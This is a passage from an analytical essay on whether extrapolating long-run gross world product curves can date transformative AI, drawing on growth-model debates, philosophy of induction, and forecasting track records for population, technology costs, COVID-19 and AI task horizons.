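Roodman replied to Garfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. His own estimate for GWP is only about 0.55, so evidence against Kremer's B of 1 is not evidence against accelerating growth in general. Garfinkel accepted this and agreed that his document had switched between the two claims.

This is a good correction, but the pre-industrial evidence is still weak. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 for B counts against a value of 1 but allows 0, which would give no date.

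Roodman also complained that people on both sides discuss how well a curve fits without saying what errors they expect. Any curve matches any data if an error term can absorb whatever is left over, and he joked that this would work even for the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A proper test requires an assumption about how the errors behave, usually that they are random and independent. If the data then stay above the curve for a century and below it for the next, the curve probably has the wrong shape. He thought Kremer's was the only earlier work on long-run growth that had met this standard.

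One example is *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), which covers the years 1 to 1973. It reports an "almost perfect" fit between world output and the square of world population, with an R² of 0.998. (R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be perfect.) But two quantities that both rise sharply at the end of a long period will usually be closely related, and a few very large modern values can dominate the result. Ancient output figures are also mostly population multiplied by a guess at income, which guarantees some of the match. The period ends just after world population growth peaked, so it leaves out the decades that would test the pattern hardest.

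Roodman's standard also counts against his own curve, because the curve's errors went in the same direction for long stretches. He told Garfinkel that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" and that he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

### How much should simplicity count?

Christiano agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE were probably too unreliable to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and mostly returned him to the view he held before seeing the data, when he already favoured continuous acceleration.

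Christiano's reason was partly the number of parameters. A model with three exponential phases needs a start date and a growth rate for each phase. Even if phases in general are as likely as smooth acceleration, that probability has to be divided among all the possible dates and growth rates, so each specific version starts out less likely and has to fit the data much better to become as probable. He added that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data.

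Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like one exponential giving way to another. The figures after 1500 are still partly guesses, and potatoes and maize from the Americas may have given population an unusual one-time boost. He also thought economic history should count for at least as much as simplicity. Farming societies depended on muscle, wood and wind, most people had no education, and organised research hardly existed. Industrial societies differ in all these ways, so it would not be surprising if they could grow faster.

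Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. If each changed at a different time, their combined effect would rise fairly smoothly. Garfinkel thought that they had changed within the same few centuries and that some had caused others, though he admitted that historians' accounts of how this happened are never entirely satisfying.

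Christiano's argument about parameters is fairly strong against Hanson's specific doubling times but much weaker against Garfinkel's suggestion of one transition. The simplest version of that suggestion needs four parameters (an early growth rate, a later growth rate, a date for the change and a size for the random shocks), the same number as Roodman's model. Simplicity therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the smooth curve, and the choice depends on how much weight to give historians' accounts of what changed.

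### Would separate episodes make another one unlikely?

Roodman argued that episodic growth does not rule out another episode, and Garfinkel largely agreed. Garfinkel thought that if growth has jumped twice, a simple outside view gives more than a 50% chance of at least one more jump, depending on the starting assumptions. That is lower than the near certainty in Roodman's model, and it covers a jump at any future date, whether 2050 or 4050.

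Roodman also notes that if Hanson's modes kept arriving, each far faster than the one before, they too would produce a singularity. Hanson, however, expected growth to run into physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, and said it was unclear how many faster modes could arrive before that.

This changed Christiano's view little. He had concluded from history only that rapid acceleration might or might not come soon, which was already a big departure from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. On that view, he would learn more about timing from developments in technology than from the shape of the growth curve.

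### A curve that slows down

Recent data alone can support a very different curve. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) study total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who modelled the industrial revolution.) They find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by similar amounts over time rather than by similar percentages. Their statistical analysis favoured this additive pattern over exponential growth even when they initially assumed that additive growth was unlikely.

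Constant additions correspond to a B of −1 in the notation used for GWP, so the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. If productivity rose by 1% this year and by the same absolute amount every year afterwards, it would be 80% higher in 80 years and growing at about 0.56% a year. Steady 1% growth would raise it by about 122% over the same period.

This undermines the idea that 2% or 3% growth is the neutral assumption and only the long-run curve is speculative. It does not directly contradict Roodman, because productivity is only one part of GWP, and constant additions could have produced the long acceleration only if their size had increased over time.

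### What each curve implies for this century

The table assumes that each pattern continues. The growth rates for Hanson's curves follow from his published doubling times and transition estimates. His dates for a new growth mode depend on which earlier mode he uses as a guide.

| Curve | Growth without a new transition | Next transition |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's smooth superexponential | Passes 30% a year in the early 2040s, with a median date of infinity in 2047 | None needed |
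| Hanson's preferred three modes | Rises slowly to about 8% a year by 2100 | 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120 (1976 and 1996 have passed), then doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Hanson's sum of four modes | Stays near 4.7% a year | 2032, 2066 or 2162 (1963 has passed), then doubling every few weeks to four years |
| Garfinkel's single transition | Stays near its modern rate | Possible, with no date |
| Additive productivity, from Jones and colleagues | Productivity growth gradually falls in percentage terms | None |

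## What entitles anyone to extend a past pattern into the future?

Anyone who extends a past pattern into the future needs a reason to think that whatever produced it is still at work. A close fit to past data is not enough, because curves that fit the same data equally well can give very different forecasts.

### Why the data never pick out one curve

Suppose an economy has a size of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. A curve that doubles every year fits these figures exactly and predicts 8 for year 3. But so does every curve of this form, whatever number we choose for c:

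size in year t = 2^t + c × t × (t − 1) × (t − 2)

The added term is zero in years 0, 1 and 2, so any value of c fits the data. In year 3 the term equals 6c, so the predicted size is 8 if c is 0, 20 if c is 2, and 2 if c is −1. More data would not help, because a longer formula of the same kind can pass through a thousand points and still take any value at the next. Historical GWP figures also contain errors, so a curve only has to pass near them, and even more curves fit. Choosing between such curves is called the curve-fitting problem.

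Most people would rightly reject the formula with c in it as contrived, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

### Goodman's emeralds

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to justify extending a past pattern into the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* uses two generalisations to introduce his problem. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same form, but only the generalisation about copper supports conclusions about cases that never happened. If the thing in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity, but a man would not become a third son by walking into the room.

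Goodman then invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second generalization implies that any emerald first examined after that time will be blue.

Goodman rejected the obvious objection that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a time. He argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the chosen time and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

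Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which is how much people have used a word in past predictions. "Green" is far better entrenched than "grue", so when hypotheses using the two words have the same record, he prefers the one that uses "green". He called a hypothesis projectible if it has some support, nothing has contradicted it, some cases remain unchecked, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is ruled out by a better entrenched one. If two conflicting hypotheses remain and neither has better entrenched words, neither is projectible.

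Not all philosophers accept this, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it fails to solve the problem. One worry is that entrenchment describes our habits, and it is unclear why emeralds should conform to them.

### A "grue" for economic growth

We can build the same problem out of growth curves. One hypothesis is that the growth rate of GWP always rises with the size of the economy. Another is that it rose with size until 1960 and then stayed where it was. On data up to 1960 the two fit equally well, because they agree about every year in the record. On the straight line that Roodman drew through his data, growth in 1960 is about 2.1% a year. The first hypothesis takes it to 6.4% by 2019 and to infinity in 2047, and the second leaves it at 2.1% forever. (Actual growth averaged 3.9% a year between 1950 and 2000, so neither version of the line is very accurate.)

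The switch in 1960 looks as contrived as "grue", but which hypothesis looks simpler depends on what we measure. If we track the percentage growth rate, "it stays constant" is about as simple as a description can be. If we track 1/y^B, steady superexponential growth is the simple case because this quantity falls by the same amount every year, while exponential growth looks complicated.

Entrenchment doesn't settle this very convincingly. Economists have projected constant percentage growth far more often than superexponential growth, but they formed that habit during a period of fairly steady growth, and the importance of that period is in dispute.

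The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a more useful idea from the philosopher Marc Lange. He asks whether a hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, meaning a set of separate claims merely joined together. Evidence for one of those claims doesn't support the others. "Superexponential until 1960, exponential after" seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, since thousands of years of accelerating growth would give no reason to expect a steady growth rate afterwards.

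However, we can replace the date with a condition and say that growth rises with size for as long as extra output leads to extra people. This rule implies almost the same about the distant past as "superexponential throughout", but it allows for a change in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by half. The condition therefore stopped holding at about the time GWP began to fall behind the curve. Like the claim about copper, the rule also covers cases that never happened, such as what growth would have been if families had stayed large. But people thought of it after birth rates had fallen, so its fit to the slowdown is little evidence for it.

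### Why simpler curves usually predict better

Statisticians have a partial answer to the curve-fitting problem that does not depend on how words have been used in the past. Real data contain random errors, and a very flexible curve can overfit by bending to follow them. It then fits the old data better but new data worse, because the new errors will be different.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why simplicity helps. Akaike had found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

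score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − k

This score is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where k is the number of adjustable parameters and higher is better. Statisticians usually multiply it by −2, so that lower is better. Fitting makes every model look better than it is, and subtracting k corrects for that on average.

Suppose we fit two models to ten figures. A straight line has three parameters (its height, its slope and the size of its errors) and typically misses by 10%. A more flexible curve has six parameters and typically misses by 8%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the log of the probability that each model assigns to the figures is the number of figures times ln(1 ÷ typical error), plus a constant that is the same for both models and that the table omits.

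| Number of figures | Score of the line | Score of the flexible curve | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.0 − 3 = 20.0 | 25.3 − 6 = 19.3 | Line |
| 20 | 46.1 − 3 = 43.1 | 50.5 − 6 = 44.5 | Flexible curve |

If there are only ten data points, the closer fit could easily come from fitting errors in the data, but with twenty, the same improvement is enough to justify three more parameters. Whether the extra parameters are justified therefore depends on how many independent data points there are, which is a serious difficulty for ancient economic data.

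AIC gives no reason to prefer either of the two growth hypotheses on data up to 1960. Both fit that data equally well, and fixing the switch at 1960 in advance adds no adjustable parameter, so their scores are the same. Estimating the date of the switch from the data instead would add a one-point penalty, which a slightly better fit after 1960 would offset.

### Filling gaps is easier than going beyond the data

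Akaike's result concerns new data from the same process that produced the old data. It is a good guide if, say, a historian finds a tax register that improves the estimate of output in 1150, because the new figure would lie between others that the model has already fitted and would come from the same kind of economy. A figure for 2046 would lie beyond the fitted data and might come from a different kind of economy. On Roodman's line, GWP doubles nearly nine times between 2019 and the start of 2046, compared with about 15 times in the previous 12,000 years.

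Rabinowicz and Rosset point out that the usual estimates of a model's error can be unsuitable when the model predicts at points outside or between those in the data. They propose corrected versions for some kinds of model. These corrections help when the process stays the same and only the points being predicted differ, but they can't be used to determine whether the process will change.

Professional economic forecasters face that problem constantly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, note that criteria such as Akaike's were designed with stable processes in mind, while real forecasters have to cope with sudden shifts. In simulations from an article of the same title, when a structural break came after the end of the data, it accounted for most of the forecast error, and the method of choosing a model made almost no difference.

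Those simulations also included a method that just repeats the latest value. It improved forecasts when a break had occurred at the end of the data, but made them worse when there was no break or the break was still to come. The choice between Roodman's curve and recent growth of about 3% is similar. Recent growth is the better starting point if something changed in the twentieth century; otherwise, the long curve is. We can't tell whether something changed from a good fit or a small number of parameters.

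### Does it matter whether the prediction came first?

People are usually more impressed by a theory that predicts a result than by one adjusted to match it. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting.

They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. If both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare their theories' AIC scores, it doesn't matter that Penny made predictions and Annie didn't. But if we know neither the theories nor how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and so a reason to trust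 her theory more. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Dellsén (2025) argues for Annie's side in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*.

A distinction by the philosopher John Worrall, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, is probably more relevant to Roodman's curve than overfitting is. Roodman fitted four adjustable parameters to about three dozen figures, and everyone can see how he did it. Worrall's distinction can be seen in the theory that light is a wave, which does not imply any particular wavelength for the yellow light of a sodium lamp. Physicists can shine the lamp through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands. Those bands then support the claim "light is a wave with this wavelength" only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave.

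In the same way, the GWP figures determine the values of s and B, and therefore the date of 2047. The figures support that date only if there is separate evidence for the general equation. For Worrall, such evidence could come from data that weren't needed to set the parameters. Roodman, like Penny, predicted later figures from earlier ones, and those predictions could have provided some. But Penny's theory earns extra trust because her predictions succeed, while Roodman's missed in the same direction for long stretches.

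The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. A good overall fit is not a severe test of smooth acceleration, because the curve could also fit a history with a single jump in growth. Predicting when growth will speed up or slow down would be a much more severe test, and the model did worst at this.

### How much evidence do 12,000 years contain?

Long-run growth figures contain much less evidence than the length of the record suggests. There is only one world economy, and its figures are not independent, because a shock that lasts a century affects every estimate from that century. More frequent measurements add little, since seventy annual figures since 1950 cover the same episode as seven figures a decade apart, only in more detail.

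It may also make more sense to count the evidence in doublings of the economy than in years. If growth depends on the size of the economy, we need to observe the economy at many different sizes. GWP doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. The years since 1950 make up less than 1% of that time but contain nearly four of the doublings, about a quarter of the total. The recent slowdown is therefore a large part of the evidence, and the part with the best data, even though it looks like a brief interruption when measured in years.

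### A straight line that depends on its axis

In Roodman's most persuasive graph, 12,000 years of GWP lie close to a straight line. On ordinary axes, the data look like a hockey stick. When he spaces $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion equally on the vertical axis, exponential growth becomes a straight line, but the data bend sharply away from it. He then gives equal space on the horizontal axis to each tenfold fall in the number of years left until 2047. Now the data look straight, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples".

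As Roodman says openly, he chose 2047 by fitting the model, so the axis already assumes the date that the line appears to point to. The stretched axis also changes which years look important, because the 18 years from 2019 to 2037 take up about four-fifths as much space as the 72 years before 2019.

We can check how straight the line is by calculating its slope between pairs of data points from Roodman's series. The slope measures how steeply GWP rises as the time left shrinks, and it would be the same everywhere on a perfectly straight line.

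| Period | Slope if the axis ends in 2047 | Slope if the axis ends in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 CE–1820 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1820–1950 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1950–2000 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 2000–2019 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The data form a straighter line when the axis ends in 2047 than when it ends in 2100, which makes them bend upwards after 1820. Finding a near-future end date that works this well is a real result, because exponential growth would not look straight with any such date. But even in the 2047 column, the slope varies between 1.0 and 2.7, which is hard to see on the graph. The slope since 2000 is about half what it was in the previous fifty years, and the projection starts from there.

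### The answer changes with the variable

The three most obvious measures of human progress give three different patterns. World population growth accelerated until 1968 and has slowed since. Gross world product (GWP) also accelerated for a long time, but its growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other historically poor countries have been catching up with rich ones. Income per person in industrial countries has grown at a fairly stable rate for about a century. Extending the GWP pattern produces a singularity in 2047, but extending the pattern in rich countries' incomes never produces one.

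Gross world product (GWP) can't keep accelerating if population and average income each keep growing at a steady rate, because its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. At the rates behind Roodman's inside view, 0.7% a year for population and 1.7% for income, GWP would grow at about 2.4% a year. This is a real instance of Goodman's problem, because each pattern has a long record and projecting one means giving up another.

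Roodman chose GWP on the grounds that output is a better indicator than population of how much a society can innovate. That is sensible, but it is a claim about what causes growth, and it does not clearly favour total output over, for example, the number of researchers or research spending.

### What a known mechanism adds

A mechanism can justify extending a pattern when the pattern alone does not. Suppose a club for third sons is meeting in the room from the earlier example. Finding that two or three of the men there are third sons would then be good evidence that the next man to come in is one too, but only until the meeting ends. In Goodman's terms, a new word can inherit entrenchment from an established one, so there is more reason to extend a growth exponent that follows from well-tested economics than one read off a graph.

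The feedback loop between people and ideas justifies extending the pattern across much of the historical record. It gives a reason to expect that larger economies grew faster even in centuries with no reliable figures, and to think the acceleration before 1900 was not a coincidence. It gives much less support for extending the pattern past the demographic transition, which broke the loop.

Predicting a date from a mechanism also requires values for its parameters. Astronomers can predict a comet's return after watching a small part of its orbit because they already know, from many other planets and comets, how the sun's pull weakens with distance. Roodman, by contrast, estimates B and s from the same single history he wants to extend. The closest thing to a second case is Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, which implied a very different research productivity from his figures for the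 whole world.

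## When have trend extrapolations predicted well?

Trend extrapolations have predicted well when the process behind the data stayed stable and the forecast did not reach far beyond the observed data. They have often done so without explaining what caused the trend, so it is too strong to object to growth curves on the grounds that only a causal model can forecast. A long record of successful forecasts in similar cases can also be a good reason to expect a pattern to continue.

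### What the forecasting competitions tested

In 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published the results of a competition on 1,001 series of business, economic and population data. Participants forecast the last part of each series, which the organisers had held back. The forecasts reached at most six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months ahead for monthly data. Complicated statistical methods did not reliably beat simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

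Makridakis's fourth forecasting competition, in 2018, tested forecasts of 100,000 time series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than a plain average of three smoothing methods. Six entries relied on machine learning alone, and none beat that average. In the fifth competition, where entrants forecast four weeks of sales at Walmart, machine learning methods outperformed simple ones and took the top places. The winner beat the best of the organisers' standard methods by more than 20%.

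These competitions mostly compared one kind of extrapolation with another, so it is a bit misleading to cite them, as people often do, as evidence that forecasters can do without causes. The economist Charles Nelson ran a more direct test in 1972. He compared a large model of the American economy, which had equations for how its parts affect each other, to simple equations that predicted each quantity only from its own past. The simple equations mostly did better beyond the period used for fitting. None of these tests covered forecasts several decades ahead.

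### How a correct causal model can lose

In the 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry explained why a good causal model can forecast less accurately than a crude rule. Suppose a bakery normally sells 100 loaves a day, and after an unusual day sales move halfway back to 100. The baker forecasts from this pattern, and his model is correct until a rival opens across the street and sales fall to 60 a day and stay there. On the first day, the baker and someone who simply repeats yesterday's figure both forecast 100, which is 40 too high. From the second day on, repeating yesterday's figure gives the right forecast. The baker still expects sales to move halfway back to 100, so he forecasts 80 every day, which is 20 too high.

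The baker understood his customers well, but his model left out the rival. Including the rival would help only if he knew when the rival was coming.

Roodman's model has the same weakness, because its forecasts always return towards the growth rate that the size of the economy implies. If the demographic transition permanently lowered the normal rate, the forecasts would be too high decade after decade, as they have been since 1990. Assuming that the recent growth rate will continue avoids this error but could never predict an acceleration.

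### Why knowledge did not improve population forecasts

Demographers know a lot about why birth rates change, but that knowledge has improved their forecasts surprisingly little. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, reviewed the main theories of fertility and found very little that a forecaster could use.

The theories could be right and still be useless for forecasting population. Keyfitz accepted that births in poor countries would fall some time after deaths did, but nobody could say whether the delay would be five years or thirty. The longer delay could leave a country with more than twice as many people. He also believed that people from small generations have more children because they face less competition for jobs. But women were also moving into paid work, which reduced births, and he couldn't tell which effect would be larger. Births also depend on the state of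 the economy, which is harder to forecast 20 years ahead than population is.

Keyfitz concluded that causal knowledge is essential for policy but only desirable for forecasting. A government has to understand causes to know the effect of raising the minimum age of marriage, but a telephone company can forecast how many customers there will be from an observed regularity for as long as it holds. He thought that population forecasting owed its successes to such regularities.

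Trend extrapolations do badly at turning points. Fertility in many of today's rich countries fell from about 1870 to 1935, and forecasters did well by assuming it would keep falling. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Theory Improve Population Forecasts?*, an earlier version of the same article, adds that the forecasts of the 1930s and 1940s were far too low. Forecasters had missed both the baby boom in rich countries and the sharp fall in death rates in poor ones.

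This is a serious problem for dating transformative AI, which requires predicting when growth will rise from about 3% a year to 20% or 30%. Judged by the last 70 years, that rise would be a turning point. The long-run curve contains no information about why the recent slow stretch should end soon, even if that stretch is the exception, as a defender of the curve could argue.

Keyfitz also doubted that a plausible explanation makes a curve much more trustworthy. The explanation for the S-shaped logistic curve is that growth slows as a population uses up its resources, but he saw little evidence that the curve fitted past populations better than another S-shaped curve with no such explanation. Past data were not even enough to clearly distinguish the logistic curve from a hyperbola, which could not describe the future because it reached infinity within a generation or two.

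He expected experts to forecast better than ignorant forecasters, and he trusted demographers most because their reading had sharpened their judgement. But demographers' standard method, which forecasts births, deaths and migration separately, usually extrapolates each of them without a theory of what drives it. The method did much better than the 1960 population formula because it extrapolates better-chosen quantities.

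### How well do technology trends hold up?

The best evidence for extrapolating over decades comes from the costs of technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They predicted later figures from earlier ones, a method called hindcasting that Roodman also used to test his own curve.

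Two of the formulas allow a rough test of whether including a cause improves a forecast. In the general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, regardless of how much manufacturers produce. In Wright's law, cost falls as the total number of units produced grows, because manufacturers learn by making them. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

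Moore's law did so well because production usually grew exponentially too, and it then gives nearly the same forecasts as Wright's law. The forecasts would differ if production suddenly stopped, or if a government paid for a lot more of it. Wright's law predicts cost from total production, and it was tested using the actual production figures. A real forecaster would have to forecast production first to predict the cost in a given year.

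A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Even the better formulas gave much less precise forecasts for years further ahead. Using Moore's law and data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

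Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes by the same average amount each year plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks never fade. If a forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes and looks τ (tau) years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to:

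τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which adds more error with every year of the forecast. New shocks matter more until the forecast horizon exceeds the length of the data (τ above m), after which errors in the trend matter more. The next table applies the full formula, which also allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks. It gives the expected error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

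| Yearly changes used | Error 5 years ahead | Error 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. Using only six years of costs for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, apparently because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Forecasts also improved with more years of data, roughly as expected if the underlying trends were stable. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

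Experts have sometimes done much worse. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

However, they tested only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole period, dropping 13 of the original 66, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it would have been, although they found that the basic results did not depend much on which data they included.

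The large number of cases still makes their probabilities unusually trustworthy. They estimated a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, and they could check how often errors of that relative size had occurred in thousands of earlier forecasts. Nobody can check Roodman's range around 2047 this way, because there is only one world economy.

### The curve that forecast COVID-19 deaths

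The coronavirus curve that critics complained about failed badly, but transmission models did not clearly do better. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, used the curve for its public forecasts from 25 March to 29 April 2020. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME had avoided the usual transmission models because those models assumed that everyone mixes at random, and so predicted millions of American deaths very early.

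*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's forecasts of the next day's deaths in each state. Each forecast had a range that should have included the true figure 95% of the time. In the first version, the true figure fell outside the range in 51% to 76% of states, depending on the day. In April IHME made the ranges much wider, so they included the true figure more often, but the central forecasts did not improve.

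*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) examined IHME's forecasts of intensive-care bed use in New York. The forecast ranges for 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet the true figure was much lower than any of them. Later in April the forecasts were too low, and IHME's curve fell to zero beds by the middle of May.

On 4 May IHME added a transmission stage to its model. Chin and colleagues found that 47% of New York's daily death figures fell outside the revised model's ranges. They also compared IHME's forecasts with those of three other groups and found that no group was consistently best. Only 10.2% of all the predictions came within 10% of the deaths in the data the modellers used.

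*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared models that covered many countries. IHME's original curve represented uncertainty very badly, but it tied for the best result at predicting the date of peak deaths eight weeks ahead. Its median error was still large, at 27 days, and the worst model missed by 54 days.

The differences were larger among models released in July. Twelve weeks ahead, the median error in total deaths was 23.7% for IHME's newer model and 98.8% for a model from Imperial College London. Both modelled transmission, so including a causal mechanism was not enough to make a forecast accurate. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in an updated version with the same title, say Imperial's main scenario assumed that people's movements and government restrictions would stay as they were. IHME's model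 adjusted for restrictions, mask use and the season.

These comparisons need some caution because Friedman and his colleagues were on IHME's own forecasting team, although they published their data and code. The percentage errors also look smaller because total deaths include those that happened before each forecast.

The philosophers Findl and Suárez (2021) defend IHME's early curve in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*. They argue that IHME learned which assumptions were wrong by comparing its forecasts with results, and so improved its understanding of the epidemic without a causal explanation. This seems right, but learning this way requires frequent feedback. IHME could check its forecasts every day, while Roodman's preferred series gains about one data point a decade.

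### When people respond to the trend

Friedman and colleagues suggest that transmission models often predicted too many deaths because people react to danger. When deaths rise, people avoid each other and governments impose restrictions, so infections stop growing exponentially.

Economists know a similar problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past economic data depend partly on what people expect, so they can change when a government adopts a new policy. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. But workers and companies came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, after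 which it no longer created jobs. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was 9.1%. (A jump in oil prices made both worse.)

The critique applies equally to curves and to causal models that treat behaviour as fixed. Trends can still be useful, though. The costs of many technologies kept falling steadily even as companies and customers responded to prices. The critique matters most when a forecast involves conditions people have never faced, such as explosive growth. Nobody knows how much people would save or work, or what their governments would forbid, if the economy doubled every two or three years.

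### A recent trend in AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A system's "50% time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

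The horizon kept rising, but much faster than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) and Anthropic (June 2026) both put the doubling time at about four months.

METR estimated a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.3 hours a year later, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, even though it reached only one year beyond six years of data. It is hard to tell whether the faster pace has continued, because METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

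### How do the growth curves score?

These cases suggest six conditions that make an extrapolation more trustworthy. Extrapolations of technology costs meet most of them reasonably well, but curves fitted to long-run gross world product (GWP) do not.

| Condition | Technology costs | Long-run GWP curves |
|---|---|---|
| Stable process | Fairly good: trends sometimes broke, but most forecasts remained useful | Poor: extra output stopped leading to extra people |
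| Horizon short relative to the data | Mixed: forecasts of 20 years worked, but with large errors when the data were short | Good in years, poor in growth rates |
| Many independent observations | Good: dozens of technologies, though many are chemicals | Poor: one world economy and a few dozen figures |
| Past success on new data | Good: thousands of hindcasts | Poor: too low in the nineteenth century, too high since 1990 |
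| Distance from limits | Usually good: a cost can fall by 10% a year without reaching zero | Impossible at infinity, uncertain at 30% growth |
| Little behavioural response | Fairly good: trends survived ordinary responses to prices | Poor: richer parents had fewer children |

The short forecast horizon of the growth curves is misleading, as it was for the 1960 population formula. Horizon is the measure on which the curves look best, because Roodman's median date is only 28 years after the end of a 12,000-year record.

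A forecast of solar prices assumes that prices will change at about the same rate over the next 20 years as in the past. The GWP curve requires growth to reach 30% a year, and on Roodman's line the economy has to become about 16 times as large first. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, thought that demographers essentially know the population five years ahead but cannot know it in the twenty-second century. The GWP curve reaches unfamiliar conditions much sooner than the number of years ahead would suggest.

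Physical limits rule out infinite output, but they are much weaker evidence against explosive growth. Nobody has shown that growth of 30% a year is physically impossible, and an economy might grow that fast for a while before running short of anything essential.

Past success at predicting new data probably deserves the most weight, since a method that keeps predicting correctly must be meeting the other conditions well enough. A better result on this condition would also have helped Roodman's curve the most. But a method that has predicted well can still fail, as the 1960 population formula did after about three decades.

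Extrapolating steady growth of about 3% a year does better on some of these conditions, but not all. That rate has described the world economy fairly well for several decades, and extending it does not require unprecedented growth. But the extrapolation relies on the same single economy and an even shorter history. AI that could replace human labour might also end the trend, just as smaller families interrupted the earlier acceleration. The forecasting record therefore supports using the recent growth rate for the next decade or so, but gives much less reason to trust it for the rest of the century.

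## Can causal growth models date the arrival of transformative AI?

Causal growth models can't yet date the arrival of transformative AI. They explain how growth would change once machines could do people's work, but economists have to supply the date themselves, either by assuming it or by extrapolating trends in spending, computing power or similar quantities. The objection to fitted curves therefore applies to these extrapolations too, though less strongly, because people can measure the trends directly.

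### How automation makes growth accelerate

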